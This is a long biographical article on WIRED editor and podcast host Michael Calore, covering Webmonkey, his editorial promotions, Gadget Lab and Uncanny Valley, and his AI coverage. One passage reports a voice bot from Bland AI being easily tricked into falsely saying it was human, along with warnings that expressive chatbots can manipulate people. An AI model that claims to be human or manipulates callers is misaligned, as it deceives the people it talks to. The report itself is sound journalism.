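# Michael Calore: WIRED editor and technology podcast host

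## How did Michael Calore rise from Webmonkey to lead WIRED's consumer tech and culture coverage?

Michael Calore has spent more than two decades as a journalist and editor at WIRED, an American magazine and website about technology and its effects on culture, business and politics. His early readers were mostly people who built websites. He edited Webmonkey, a tutorial site for web developers, and covered browsers and web standards as a news editor and reporter. In January 2024 he became WIRED's director of consumer tech and culture, in charge of product coverage, cultural reporting and practical advice for readers in the United States and Britain. He also co-hosted the WIRED podcasts Gadget Lab and then, until December 2025, Uncanny Valley. Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of his work.

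### WIRED, HotWired and Webmonkey

A group led by Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe founded WIRED in 1993 and became known as Wired Ventures, according to Harvard's Nieman Lab. In October 1994 the company opened HotWired, the first commercial magazine on the web. HotWired published its own articles rather than those from the print magazine, and it relied on corporate sponsorship. AT&T ran the web's first banner advertisement there. Several other sites grew out of HotWired, including the search engine HotBot, the news site Wired News and Webmonkey.

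Webmonkey started in August 1996. Many WIRED readers wanted to build their own sites, and its tutorials taught both beginners and professionals how, covering page design, programming, databases and online shops. The staff also posted a short item each day from Tuesday through Friday, and Webmonkey's *The Monkey Bite Archive* (2001) preserves some of them. One from 17 January 2001 sent developers to a new Apple site with advice on making a page look the same in every browser and on every operating system. Developers often faced this problem because browsers displayed the same code differently.

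The magazine and the websites came under separate ownership in 1998. Rossetto and Metcalfe lost control of WIRED to investors, who sold the magazine to the publisher Condé Nast, and later that year the search company Lycos announced it would buy the web business. Lycos completed the purchase in June 1999 for stock then worth about $83 million, according to Adweek's *Condé Nast Buys Wired News For $25M*. Wired News continued to publish the magazine's articles under a contract and did its own reporting on technology and science. Because it kept the name, many people never realized that the magazine no longer owned it, according to CNNMoney's *Wired magazine gets wired again* (2006).

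### Snowboards, music and an uncertain starting date

Before writing about technology, Calore covered snowboarding and skateboarding as a journalist and worked in the music industry, according to his speaker biography from SF MusicTech (2012), a conference on music and technology. The biography gives no dates or employers for either job. Music remained a sideline in 2012, when he played bass in an indie rock band and worked regularly as a DJ in San Francisco.

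It is unclear when Calore joined WIRED. A 2012 SF MusicTech biography credited him with "over a decade" in various roles there, so he must have joined by about 2002. Every role it lists is on the web side of the business. If he started on that side, as seems likely, his first employer was Lycos, not Condé Nast.

Webmonkey's advertising income shrank in the dot-com crash, and the site laid off seven of its ten employees. Terra Networks, the Spanish company that had taken over Lycos, closed Webmonkey in 2004. It came back in February 2006 but stopped again later that year.

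In July 2006 Condé Nast bought Wired News for $25 million from Lycos, then owned by the South Korean company Daum. The deal reunited the magazine with its website after eight years. Adweek reported that Lycos kept Webmonkey, HotWired and HotBot, so Webmonkey's tutorials stayed under separate ownership for almost two more years.

### Editing Webmonkey

Condé Nast bought Webmonkey and HotWired in 2008 and put Webmonkey back online that May. Calore wrote the opening notice, "Welcome to the All New Webmonkey", dated 17 May, so he was working on the site by then. He may also have worked on it before it closed in 2004.

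The new Webmonkey was a wiki, a site whose readers can write and change the pages. Web tutorials go out of date as browsers and coding standards change, and Webmonkey had years of old ones in its archive. The staff did not want to keep rewriting them all, so they invited readers to share the work. The media reporter Rafat Ali quoted the site's explanation, "It was an easy decision," in *Wired Buys Back HotWired and Webmonkey Too; Relaunches Latter* without naming its writer. Ali was writing at the time of the relaunch, so the words may well be Calore's. Condé Nast also hoped that the format would foster a community of web developers, according to ClickZ's *Condé Nast Expands Wired Digital via Acquisitions*.

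Condé Nast bought the technology news site Ars Technica in the same month, and it already owned Reddit. Sarah Chubb, who ran the company's digital division, told ClickZ that the combined group would reach 19 to 20 million visitors a month, mainly well-educated men with high incomes, and that advertisers wanted this audience. By Ali's account, the company had spent just over $50 million on its acquisitions. Webmonkey was a small part of that. It had a well-known name, but its archive needed a lot of repair.

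The wiki lasted less than two years. Opening the pages to everyone was meant to save the editors work, but it also let in spam, so the site went back to ordinary articles. Calore announced the change in March 2010 in a second notice, again titled "Welcome to the All New Webmonkey". Scott Gilbertson then wrote the regular new articles until WIRED stopped producing them in May 2013. After that, the site's address redirected to WIRED's.

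Calore also oversaw WIRED's How-To Wiki. His third job in this period was editing and reporting news about web browsers, social networking, web apps and web standards, the shared technical rules that allow a page to work in more than one browser. Webmonkey covered much of the same material, but as lessons rather than news. SF MusicTech gives no dates for these jobs, and some of them may have overlapped.

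### From reviews to the director's job

By 2012 Calore was WIRED's product reviews editor, responsible for the consumer product reviews on its website. Unlike a tutorial, which has to show readers how to build something, a review has to help them decide whether to spend money, and its editor must be willing to publish an unfavorable verdict.

He later became a senior editor, though it is not clear when. He still held that title at the start of 2024, according to *WIRED USA announces editorial updates* (2024), a notice from DIARY directory, a London service that tracks media job changes.

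Katie Drummond, WIRED's global editorial director, announced Calore's promotion in a memo to staff on 8 January 2024. *Wired names Barrett its executive editor* (Roush, 2024) reproduces the memo in full. Calore would oversee all of WIRED's Gear, Culture and Service coverage in the US and the UK, in the first of three director positions Drummond was creating to support the newsroom. He would report to Brian Barrett, a former editor-in-chief of the technology site Gizmodo who had spent eight years at WIRED and was returning as executive editor on 16 January. Barrett would oversee the news teams himself and hire the other two directors.

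Drummond praised Calore's "deep understanding of all things WIRED" and his eagerness to try new things. Memos of this sort are always complimentary, so the appointment itself is better evidence than the praise. For the first of the new posts, Drummond picked someone who had been at WIRED since about the Lycos years, and gave him two areas, Gear and Service, that were close to his longtime work. Culture was further from the jobs he is known to have held at WIRED, although he had worked in music before.

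Gear is WIRED's product coverage. The term "service journalism" is less familiar outside the trade. An Online News Association biography of Alan Henry, a WIRED service journalism editor, said his stories help readers use their technology better and have a healthier relationship with it. The How-To Wiki was an early example of similar work.

Drummond's memo did not list the decisions that come with the job, but an editor at this level generally chooses which subjects to cover and which writers and editors to assign. For reviews, that includes deciding which products to test and what standard they have to meet. The director would not normally edit every article, since each desk has its own editors.

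Reviewing products has become a more delicate part of Calore's job as WIRED has grown more adversarial toward the technology industry. *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, contrasted technology journalism that cheerfully shows off Silicon Valley's new toys with the view of WIRED's staff, who think their purpose is to hold powerful companies and people to account. Calore's department can review products critically, as good reviews do, but it has to cover products from some of the same companies that WIRED's reporters investigate.

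On 28 January 2026, Barrett told the staff that Miles Klee, a digital culture writer most recently at *Rolling Stone*, was joining the culture desk as a senior writer. Klee would work with an editor named Manisha from day to day and report to Calore, according to the memo in *Wired hires Klee as senior writer* (Roush, 2026). So there was at least one editor between Calore and the desk's daily work. How much of the decision to hire Klee was Calore's is unknown.

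WIRED also defines culture broadly enough to include Klee's beat, the stranger parts of the internet. Barrett called reporting on how online life affects everyday life "a top priority for WIRED". Barrett's memo did not give Calore's title, but having a culture writer report to Calore fits the job that Drummond described two years earlier. The memo is the most recent dated confirmation of Calore's position.

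## What did Calore do on Gadget Lab and Uncanny Valley, and how did his time as host end?

Calore was a host of WIRED's weekly podcast for about ten years while also working as an editor. The show was called Gadget Lab until October 2024 and Uncanny Valley after that. His regular co-host under both names was Lauren Goode, a WIRED journalist who is now a senior correspondent. They left the show together in December 2025, though Calore stayed at WIRED.

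### How a Gadget Lab episode worked

A new episode usually came out on Thursday and ran for about half an hour. Calore and Goode discussed one subject, most often with a WIRED writer who had just reported on it. At the end, each person recommended something, not necessarily related to the subject. WIRED reporter Boone Ashworth produced the show. The old episodes are still in the feed of WIRED's *Uncanny Valley*, and their notes show that the format barely changed between 2022 and 2024.

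The episode of 29 September 2022 is typical. The food writer Joe Ray, who reviews kitchen equipment for WIRED, joined the hosts to discuss whether app-controlled cookers, $400 touchscreen toasters and refrigerators with Wi-Fi help people cook better. Ray then recommended a cookbook, Goode recommended pasta with chickpeas, and Calore recommended a coffee scale with a timer.

Some guests came from outside WIRED. Mark Bergen discussed his history of YouTube, and Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* described posting deliberately infuriating questions on the social network Threads. Other episodes had no guest. In one from August 2022, Goode told Calore about digital picture frames that come with an NFT, a piece of digital art whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain.

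When one host was away, the other hosted the show. Goode missed the September 2022 episode on the iPhone 14, so Calore discussed Apple's announcements with Julian Chokkattu, a WIRED reviews editor. That week he recommended that listeners help the planet by not buying a new iPhone unless they really needed one. In August 2024 he again hosted without Goode, and talked with WIRED writer Aarian Marshall about the shortage of electric car charging stations.

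Calore's recommendations were often about music, an industry he had worked in earlier. They included the songs of Patrice Rushen, an album by MJ Lenderman, and the punk singer Kathleen Hanna's memoir. He also told listeners to buy a used film camera and shoot a few rolls.

After his promotion in January 2024, some of Calore's guests came from his own department, so he was interviewing people whose work he was responsible for. That September, Chokkattu and Adrienne So, both product reviews editors, came on to discuss Apple's new phones, watches and earphones. Calore would have known the subject well, but the setting didn't suit tough questioning.

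### When Calore and Goode joined

It is not clear when Gadget Lab began or when Calore first hosted it. In the farewell episode of December 2025, Goode said she had been on the show for "nearly eight years" and Calore for a decade. That would mean she started in early 2018 and he in about 2015, but a remark by Calore about the show's first year may point to an earlier start.

Goode's figure of a decade is the best available for how long Calore was a host, though it is a round number and may be an estimate. One directory's episode list for WIRED's *Uncanny Valley*, which includes Gadget Lab, can't confirm it because the oldest episodes are probably missing. The list has 446 episodes, but a weekly show would have made more than 500 in ten years, and this one came out more than once a week for much of 2025.

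### From Gadget Lab to Uncanny Valley

In early September 2024, WIRED (2024) was still advertising Gadget Lab to subscribers of its recorded articles, but the show was over six weeks later.

The last episode, "Some Personal News", came out on 17 October. Ashworth, usually the producer, was the guest, and the subject was collars that use AI to guess what a pet is thinking and speak for it. In the episode notes, WIRED (2024) called this the end of Gadget Lab "at least in its current form" and said Goode and Calore would return with a third host, a new title and "a new angle on our coverage".

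A trailer on 24 October introduced the third host, their WIRED colleague Zoë Schiffer. The new title combined Silicon Valley with the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot or image that looks almost human. WIRED kept the same feed, so Gadget Lab's subscribers received the new show automatically.

Uncanny Valley's first full episode, on 31 October, was about the clothes of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He had worn hoodies for years but now wore gold chains and oversized T-shirts that he had helped design. The hosts discussed how his new style fit with Meta's future. The next three episodes were also about people and companies rather than products: tech companies ordering staff back to the office, Silicon Valley figures trying to avoid death, and whether the industry is really libertarian.

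WIRED's descriptions of the two shows suggest a change from helping listeners choose products to explaining how the industry's leaders think. WIRED said *Gadget Lab* covered the gadgets, apps and services that listeners needed to know about, and "which ones you can move to the virtual trash bin". It said *Uncanny Valley* offered "an insider look at the people, power, and influence of Silicon Valley". Its examples of likely subjects for *Uncanny Valley* were a decision made inside a tech company, a chief executive's odd new habit and the growth of generative AI.

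Gadget Lab had never been only about gadgets, so the break was less sharp than the descriptions make it look. The show released eleven episodes between 21 July and 29 September 2022, and six were mainly about consumer devices, such as Samsung's folding phones and Peloton's rowing machine. The other five covered Facebook's transformation into Meta, Instagram's push into video, climate tax credits, the history of YouTube, and a hacker's way around John Deere's controls on its tractors.

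Some episodes combined shopping advice with discussion of how companies behave. On 10 October 2024, a week before Gadget Lab ended, the hosts and the WIRED writer Paresh Dave discussed Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbell cameras. They covered new features, privacy, vigilantism and Ring's close relationship with the police. The episode notes linked to WIRED's buying guides and to its explanation of why it had stopped recommending Ring cameras for a couple of years. Calore suggested a decoy for tenants whose landlords insist on a camera. Uncanny Valley continued to cover how companies behave but dropped most of the shopping advice.

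WIRED called the new show "a fresh reboot" but did not explain in its announcement why it wanted one. Judging by the timing and the new description, the likeliest reason is that the podcast was following WIRED's more adversarial turn.

### More episodes and more hosts in 2025

Uncanny Valley began as a weekly conversation among three people. During 2025 it became a feed of several shows, and Calore appeared in only one of them.

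The first change brought in Katie Drummond, who had promoted Calore the year before. In an undated description, WIRED assigned her a Tuesday conversation about the week's news and left Thursdays to Goode, Calore and Schiffer. This arrangement probably dates from the spring. Masters of Scale's *Musk and DOGE inside 100 days of chaos*, an interview with Drummond about Elon Musk's cost-cutting in the US government, lists her as a co-host of Uncanny Valley, and the 100 days in its title ended in late April.

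By the summer, Drummond was supposed to join Goode and Calore on Thursdays, while Schiffer moved to a separate news episode on Fridays, according to the description of WIRED's *Uncanny Valley*. In practice, the Thursday lineup varied. Of the eight Thursday episodes from 10 July to 28 August, three name both Goode and Calore in their notes, and none names Drummond. Some of the notes don't name any host, so she may have taken part in those episodes. One of the eight was a repeat of the 2024 episode on avoiding death.

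On 19 August WIRED announced a third strand, The Big Interview, in which Drummond would talk to a well-known figure each week. The following week, her interview with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, ran for 50 minutes on Tuesday. Calore's Thursday episode, about spending less time online, lasted 28 minutes, and Schiffer's Friday roundup lasted 16. Calore's episode was about as long as a Gadget Lab episode had been, but it now made up less than a third of the week's running time.

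Calore and Goode also appeared together less regularly. In September Goode, Drummond and the features editor Jason Kehe recorded an episode before an audience at KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. WIRED's notes for the episode, *Is Silicon Valley Still the Tech Capital?* (2025), do not mention Calore. WIRED (2025) named only Goode as host of a 9 October episode about countries competing for foreign tech workers.

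### Calore as an interviewer

That autumn, Calore hosted an episode without Goode about Mark Bray, who had written a book about antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement. After the Trump administration designated antifa a domestic terrorist organization, far-right influencers targeted Bray. He received death threats that were driving him out of the United States.

Calore discussed the case with two colleagues, David Gilbert and Leah Feiger. According to WIRED's summary, they covered what had happened to Bray, how much the role of far-right influencers had grown in the past year, and what responsibility technology companies bear. Calore's job in this episode about political threats was to draw out what Gilbert and Feiger knew. Gadget Lab had used much the same format for very different topics, such as toasters.

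He often did the same for Goode. In August 2025 she told him about learning "vibe coding", or having AI write software from instructions in ordinary language, at a San Francisco startup. In December she interviewed Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, on stage at a WIRED event, then went through the main ideas with Calore in WIRED's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Isn't Afraid of the Competition*. In the episode about NFT picture frames three years earlier, Goode had also done the reporting and Calore talked it over with her. This arrangement suited a reporter and an editor, though in most episodes they worked as equals and questioned the guest together.

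### The farewell and the new hosts

Calore and Goode announced their departure on 18 December 2025, in a 26-minute episode called "Introducing A New Chapter for Uncanny Valley". They also discussed what they would be watching in technology in 2026 and what they thought people should leave behind. In its summary of the episode, WIRED (2026) said only that the two had "some news to share" and gave no reason for the change.

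The next day Schiffer reviewed the year with Brian Barrett, Calore's boss. Drummond's interviews then filled the feed for a month, with guests including the novelist Margaret Atwood and Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales.

The new lineup started on 22 January 2026, when Barrett and Feiger became co-hosts alongside Schiffer, the only one of the original three still there. Barrett had already been a guest on Gadget Lab, discussing Peloton's rowing machine in September 2022, just before he left WIRED for a time. Feiger had hosted two Friday episodes in July 2025, before her conversation with Calore about Bray.

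The new hosts covered several news stories in their first Thursday episode and again a week later. The first episode discussed President Trump at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the activities of US immigration agents, technology companies' spending on the midterm elections, and advertising in ChatGPT. Calore and Goode had usually spent a whole episode on one subject, while Schiffer had done the news roundup on Fridays. There was no separate Friday episode that first week, so it looks as if WIRED merged the two shows and kept the news format.

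That may explain why the hosts changed. Barrett ran the news side of WIRED, and Feiger had hosted episodes on immigration detention and Musk's cost-cutting effort, so both were more obvious choices than Calore for a program about the week's events. He and Goode may also have wanted to stop after so many years. WIRED did not say in its published summaries whose idea the change was.

Goode, who had interviewed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang several times, returned as a guest on 16 November 2026 to discuss his resignation from the chipmaker with Drummond. Calore does not appear in the episode notes from 20 October to 19 November, which include those for WIRED's *Why Is Everything Breaking?* (2026), or in the notes from the new hosts' first weeks. He may have appeared between those two periods, but there is no sign so far that he has returned.

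## How did AI become a regular subject of Calore's work, and what has he said about it?

Gadget Lab hardly touched on AI in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, AI was a main subject of about half its episodes. Calore usually handled it as he did other technology, by asking colleagues who had reported on it what the products did and whether they worked. He gave his own opinions less often. He thought robots would work in factories long before they worked in homes, and in December 2025 he predicted that people would stop talking to AI gadgets because the gadgets would act without being asked.

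### How often AI came up

Episode titles give a rough measure of the change. WIRED's *Explore every episode of the podcast Uncanny Valley* lists 20 entries from 12 May to 29 September 2022. None has "AI" in its title, and neither do the six before them, back to 1 April. Five of the last 20 entries under the Gadget Lab name, from 6 June to 17 October 2024, have "AI" in their titles. Those five covered Google's AI search summaries, Apple's AI features, the sale of AI startups, a new iPhone and underwater data centers. The 2022 set of 20 includes one repeat, and the 2024 set includes three.

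Counting by title misses many episodes about AI, such as "Your Photos Aren't Real", from August 2024, which was about generative AI in Google's phones. The notes that WIRED published with each episode give a higher count, with AI as a main subject in ten of the 20 entries from 2024. In the notes for the 20 entries from 2022, the term appears once, in a link to an article about Google's system for recognizing skin tones.

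This second count takes some judgment. It includes the October 2024 episode on Ring cameras, because Ring was adding AI to help owners search their recordings. It leaves out an episode on heat pumps, where AI came up only in a comparison between heating technicians' jobs and the jobs that AI might change. Calore seems to have missed one of the ten, since he gave no recommendation that week.

It is unclear how much of Calore's work in 2025 was about AI. The first episodes of Uncanny Valley, in late 2024, were not mainly about AI, but by the second half of 2025 he was discussing software written by AI, and then humanoid robots.

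### The same events two years apart

Gadget Lab covered certain company events every year, so its episodes from before and after ChatGPT can be compared. At its developer conference in May 2022, Google announced new phones, earbuds, a tablet and a watch. Calore, Goode and the reviews editor Julian Chokkattu discussed them all, debated the best shape for a smartwatch and decided it was round. At the same conference in May 2024, nearly everything Google showed used its Gemini AI model in some way, and WIRED titled that week's episode "The End of Google Search As We Know It".

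Apple's events shifted toward AI in much the same way. In June 2022 the company announced software updates and two laptops. In June 2024 it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of tools to help people write emails, clean up photos, illustrate presentations and make custom emoji. The biggest surprise at the September 2022 iPhone launch was a large, rugged watch for climbers and divers. The episode on the 2024 launch was called "The First Real AI iPhone", although the AI features did not start to arrive until the following month.

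AI became a regular subject of Calore's work because the companies he had covered for years put it into their products, so he had to cover it on a show about those products.

AI also replaced earlier promises about the future. Five of the 20 entries from 2022 were about virtual reality, Facebook's transformation into Meta, the metaverse, NFTs or Web3, a proposed version of the web built on blockchains. None of the 20 from 2024 was about any of these. WIRED described the Web3 episode as a discussion of whether Web3 would ever live up to Silicon Valley's "rosy vision", and the hosts soon asked similar questions about AI.

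### Search, phones and photographs

On 6 June 2024, Calore and Goode discussed AI Overviews, the automatically written summaries that Google had begun to put above some search results. The summaries were sometimes wrong, occasionally comically so, and even correct ones could leave out the context and credit found on their source pages. Google had reportedly reduced the number of searches that produced them.

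The guests were the WIRED writers Kate Knibbs and Reece Rogers. Rogers had reported that an AI Overview copied his work, and one topic was how it felt to see Google use WIRED's journalism in its summaries. If readers get what they need from a summary, fewer of them visit the publication that did the reporting, so the people on the show had a stake in the dispute. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but Calore, as a WIRED editor, was not a neutral moderator.

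The following week's episode, on Apple, was closer to an ordinary product discussion. Will Knight, who covers AI for WIRED, joined the hosts to consider whether Apple was behind its competitors and how its approach differed. In August, Chokkattu came on to talk about Google's new Pixel phones, whose owners could add themselves to a group photo after taking it, turn day into night, or insert objects. WIRED asked how much computer-generated scenery people would tolerate in their photographs.

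WIRED's notes summarize these conversations without separating Calore's opinions from those of Goode and the guests. His recommendations at the end of each episode are attributed to him, and of the 20 entries from 2024, only one was for an AI product. On 5 September he suggested riding in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, to get an idea of the coming future. He could recommend anything, so the scarcity of AI may mean only that he preferred to talk about books and music. Still, he recommended a food container in the week of Apple's big AI announcement, when Knight recommended a software framework for AI agents.

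Other episodes covered the AI business and its environmental effects. In August 2024 the hosts and the WIRED writer Paresh Dave discussed why large companies had begun licensing AI startups' technology and hiring their best people rather than buying the startups outright. This arrangement gave the larger company much of what it wanted from an acquisition, with less risk of attracting antitrust regulators in the US or Europe. In September, Dave and Rogers described a plan to put a data center in San Francisco Bay, where seawater would cool the processors. They also discussed the damage done by the race to power AI. Sinking a data center does not necessarily solve its environmental problems.

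### AI that passes for a person

On the episode of 18 July 2024, Goode discussed her reporting on a voice bot from the company Bland AI, which she had tested and found easy to trick into falsely saying it was human. Voice bots had begun to giggle, hesitate and flirt, and some were becoming hard to distinguish from people on the phone. Dave explained what regulators and AI watchdogs were doing to prevent such bots from misrepresenting themselves, a practice WIRED called "human-washing".

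Calore took part in this conversation, but Goode and Dave did the reporting, and WIRED's summary doesn't attribute any position to him. The conversation was mainly about whether anyone can trust a bot that insists it is human. WIRED also pointed listeners to Knight's article about researchers' warnings that emotionally expressive chatbots could manipulate people. A bot may manipulate even someone who knows it is a bot, so requiring bots to identify themselves would solve only part of the problem.

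The last Gadget Lab episode covered AI through the example of talking pet collars. WIRED objected that the animal would have no part in the conversation, since the collar did both the guessing and the talking. Calore, Goode and the producer Boone Ashworth then asked whether the new AI gadgets were helping people have better conversations. Ashworth had written about one such gadget, an AI necklace called Friend.

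### Humanoid robots

Calore's opinions are easier to identify in WIRED's *Move Aside, Chatbots*, a September 2025 episode with a full transcript. WIRED warns that the automatically generated transcript may contain errors. Kylie Robison, who covered the AI business for WIRED, filled in for Goode, and Knight was the guest. Knight had just reported that OpenAI was hiring researchers to work on AI for humanoid robots, four years after it closed its earlier robotics program.

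The hosts began by naming their favorite robot movies. Calore chose *RoboCop*, which he called "very prescient" about the privatization of the police and corporate control of public services. Most of the episode was about what the machines could do, but this passing remark was about who would own and command them.

He then put the case against humanoids to Knight, saying they had a reputation as gimmicks. He cited a video of a Boston Dynamics robot dancing, which had more than 40 million views, and said that, judging by what the company had released, dancing was "about all they're good at". He asked how that was changing. These remarks were partly a set-up for the guest, so they may not all reflect Calore's settled opinion.

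Knight replied that the hardware had improved, especially the motors that let a robot move quickly enough to keep its balance. He said companies wanted a human shape because stairs, vehicles and kitchens are built for people. But he thought the excitement had gone too far. A robot in an impressive video might be under remote control, or might succeed only once in a hundred attempts. He pointed out that after 20 years of development, self-driving cars still operated only on some roads.

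Calore gave his clearest judgment on robot butlers. Figure AI had released a video of its robot folding laundry, watering plants and filling a dog's bowl. Calore said he thought of robots in the home as "a lot further off" than robots in factories and warehouses. Knight agreed. A robot in an unfamiliar house has to find the bowl and work out how to pick it up, while a warehouse robot can do the same simple task all day.

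Calore also used the dog's bowl to explain how AI changes the way robots are programmed. In the older method, as he described it, a person shows the robot where the bowl and the food are, how to lift the bowl and where to put it. With AI, the robot has to work out how hard to grip, what it is touching and how far to tip the box so that the food comes out. This is a good explanation of why AI companies were interested in robots and why homes are difficult for robots, since the robot can get any of those small decisions wrong.

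Robison made the sharper comments about labor. She said that robots at Amazon would not unionize, which Calore called a "very good point" but did not expand on. The conversation then moved on to what the robots were doing in factories.

### A forecast of silent assistants

In his last episode as a host, on 18 December 2025, Calore predicted that silent AI assistance would replace voice-activated AI hardware, by which he meant watches, pendants, smart rings and glasses that people have to talk to. He and Goode were playing a game based on an old WIRED feature that sorts trends into "wired" (on the way in) and "tired" (on the way out), and he put the voice-activated devices under "tired" (WIRED, *Introducing a New Chapter for Uncanny Valley*, 2025, also an automated transcript).

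Goode objected that people in the AI industry were saying the opposite. They believed the future was voice agents and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. She asked him to explain.

Calore said people were in a "tunnel of despair" with AI, and that the big dream at the end of it was ambient computing, an idea he said had been around for at least a decade. When a person walks into the house, devices use sensors and location to predict what the person wants, and then they do it. Nobody has to press a button, say a wake word or tap a pair of glasses to talk to Meta's assistant.

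He thought such devices were close because OpenAI was developing a product with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's chief designer, and Meta had just hired two of Apple's top design people to work on new hardware. Calore expected devices in 2026 that would make ambient assistance possible, for the home and perhaps also for the body.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong, because both show only that rich companies were investing in hardware, not that the hardware would be silent. Calore himself called the OpenAI product a "mystery project". He also said the industry had been on the cusp of ambient computing for a long time, which is a reason to doubt that one more year would be enough. He didn't really answer Goode's objection either, since he described a future he found more attractive than talking to a pendant but didn't explain why the companies betting on voice were wrong.

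He had better grounds for doubting the talking gadgets. A year earlier, on 19 December 2024, the show had discussed the failure of products such as the Humane AI Pin, a small computer worn on clothing. According to a summary of WIRED's *All of Our Hopes and Fears for Tech* (2024), such devices were failing because they tried to replace the smartphone without doing any one thing especially well. The summary has no attribution for this argument, which would also apply to a silent device with no clear purpose.

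The forecast is in some tension with what Calore had said three months before, when he thought the home was too unpredictable for a robot butler. He now expected other machines to interpret the home well enough to act on their own. Both views can be right, because turning on a lamp is much easier than feeding a dog. But acting without a spoken command is still difficult, because the device has to infer what its owner wants and may turn on the lights when somebody is trying to sleep.

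Goode then asked about the downside, and Calore said "Privacy", adding that it would be "a tricky one". Calore didn't elaborate, and they went on to Goode's prediction. A device that waits for a command can, in principle, ignore everything else, but one that anticipates its owner's wishes has to track where people are and what they are doing. Visitors and children would be tracked too, whether or not they had agreed to it. Better design could reduce the loss of privacy but probably not remove it, because the product depends on this tracking.

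It is unclear whether the forecast came true, because Calore named no product or level of sales. The answer depends on how much a device must do. Motion-sensor lights already respond to a person's presence, so if they count, the forecast was safe when he made it. But he also described a home that does everything its owner wants, which is far more ambitious. A fair test would be whether, by December 2026, people could buy an AI device that regularly did useful things without being asked or scheduled. Confirming the other half of the forecast would require evidence that people were giving up on voice.

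### Safety and regulation

Calore has said little in public about the dangers of AI beyond privacy. When Robison asked in the robot episode what challenges humanoids faced, he answered "Don't kill people" and then "Do no harm". Knight then took up the question, saying that the kind of error that makes a chatbot state something false could do much more damage in a machine that moves.

Robison also raised the use of robots in war. Knight said that AI models were still too unreliable for many military purposes, but he worried that hype and pressure to move fast would lead people to accept more risk. Robison said "Thank God" about the limits on their use, and Calore repeated it, which is weak evidence of a position on autonomous weapons.

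The December 2024 episode on hopes and fears dealt more directly with the wider debate about AI. The hosts' concerns included surveillance, bias in medical AI and the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The summary does not attribute any of these to Calore in particular.

Calore has made no known statement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or what laws should govern it, though he may well have views on both. When regulation came up in the 2024 Gadget Lab episodes about voice bots and AI startups, Dave explained it.
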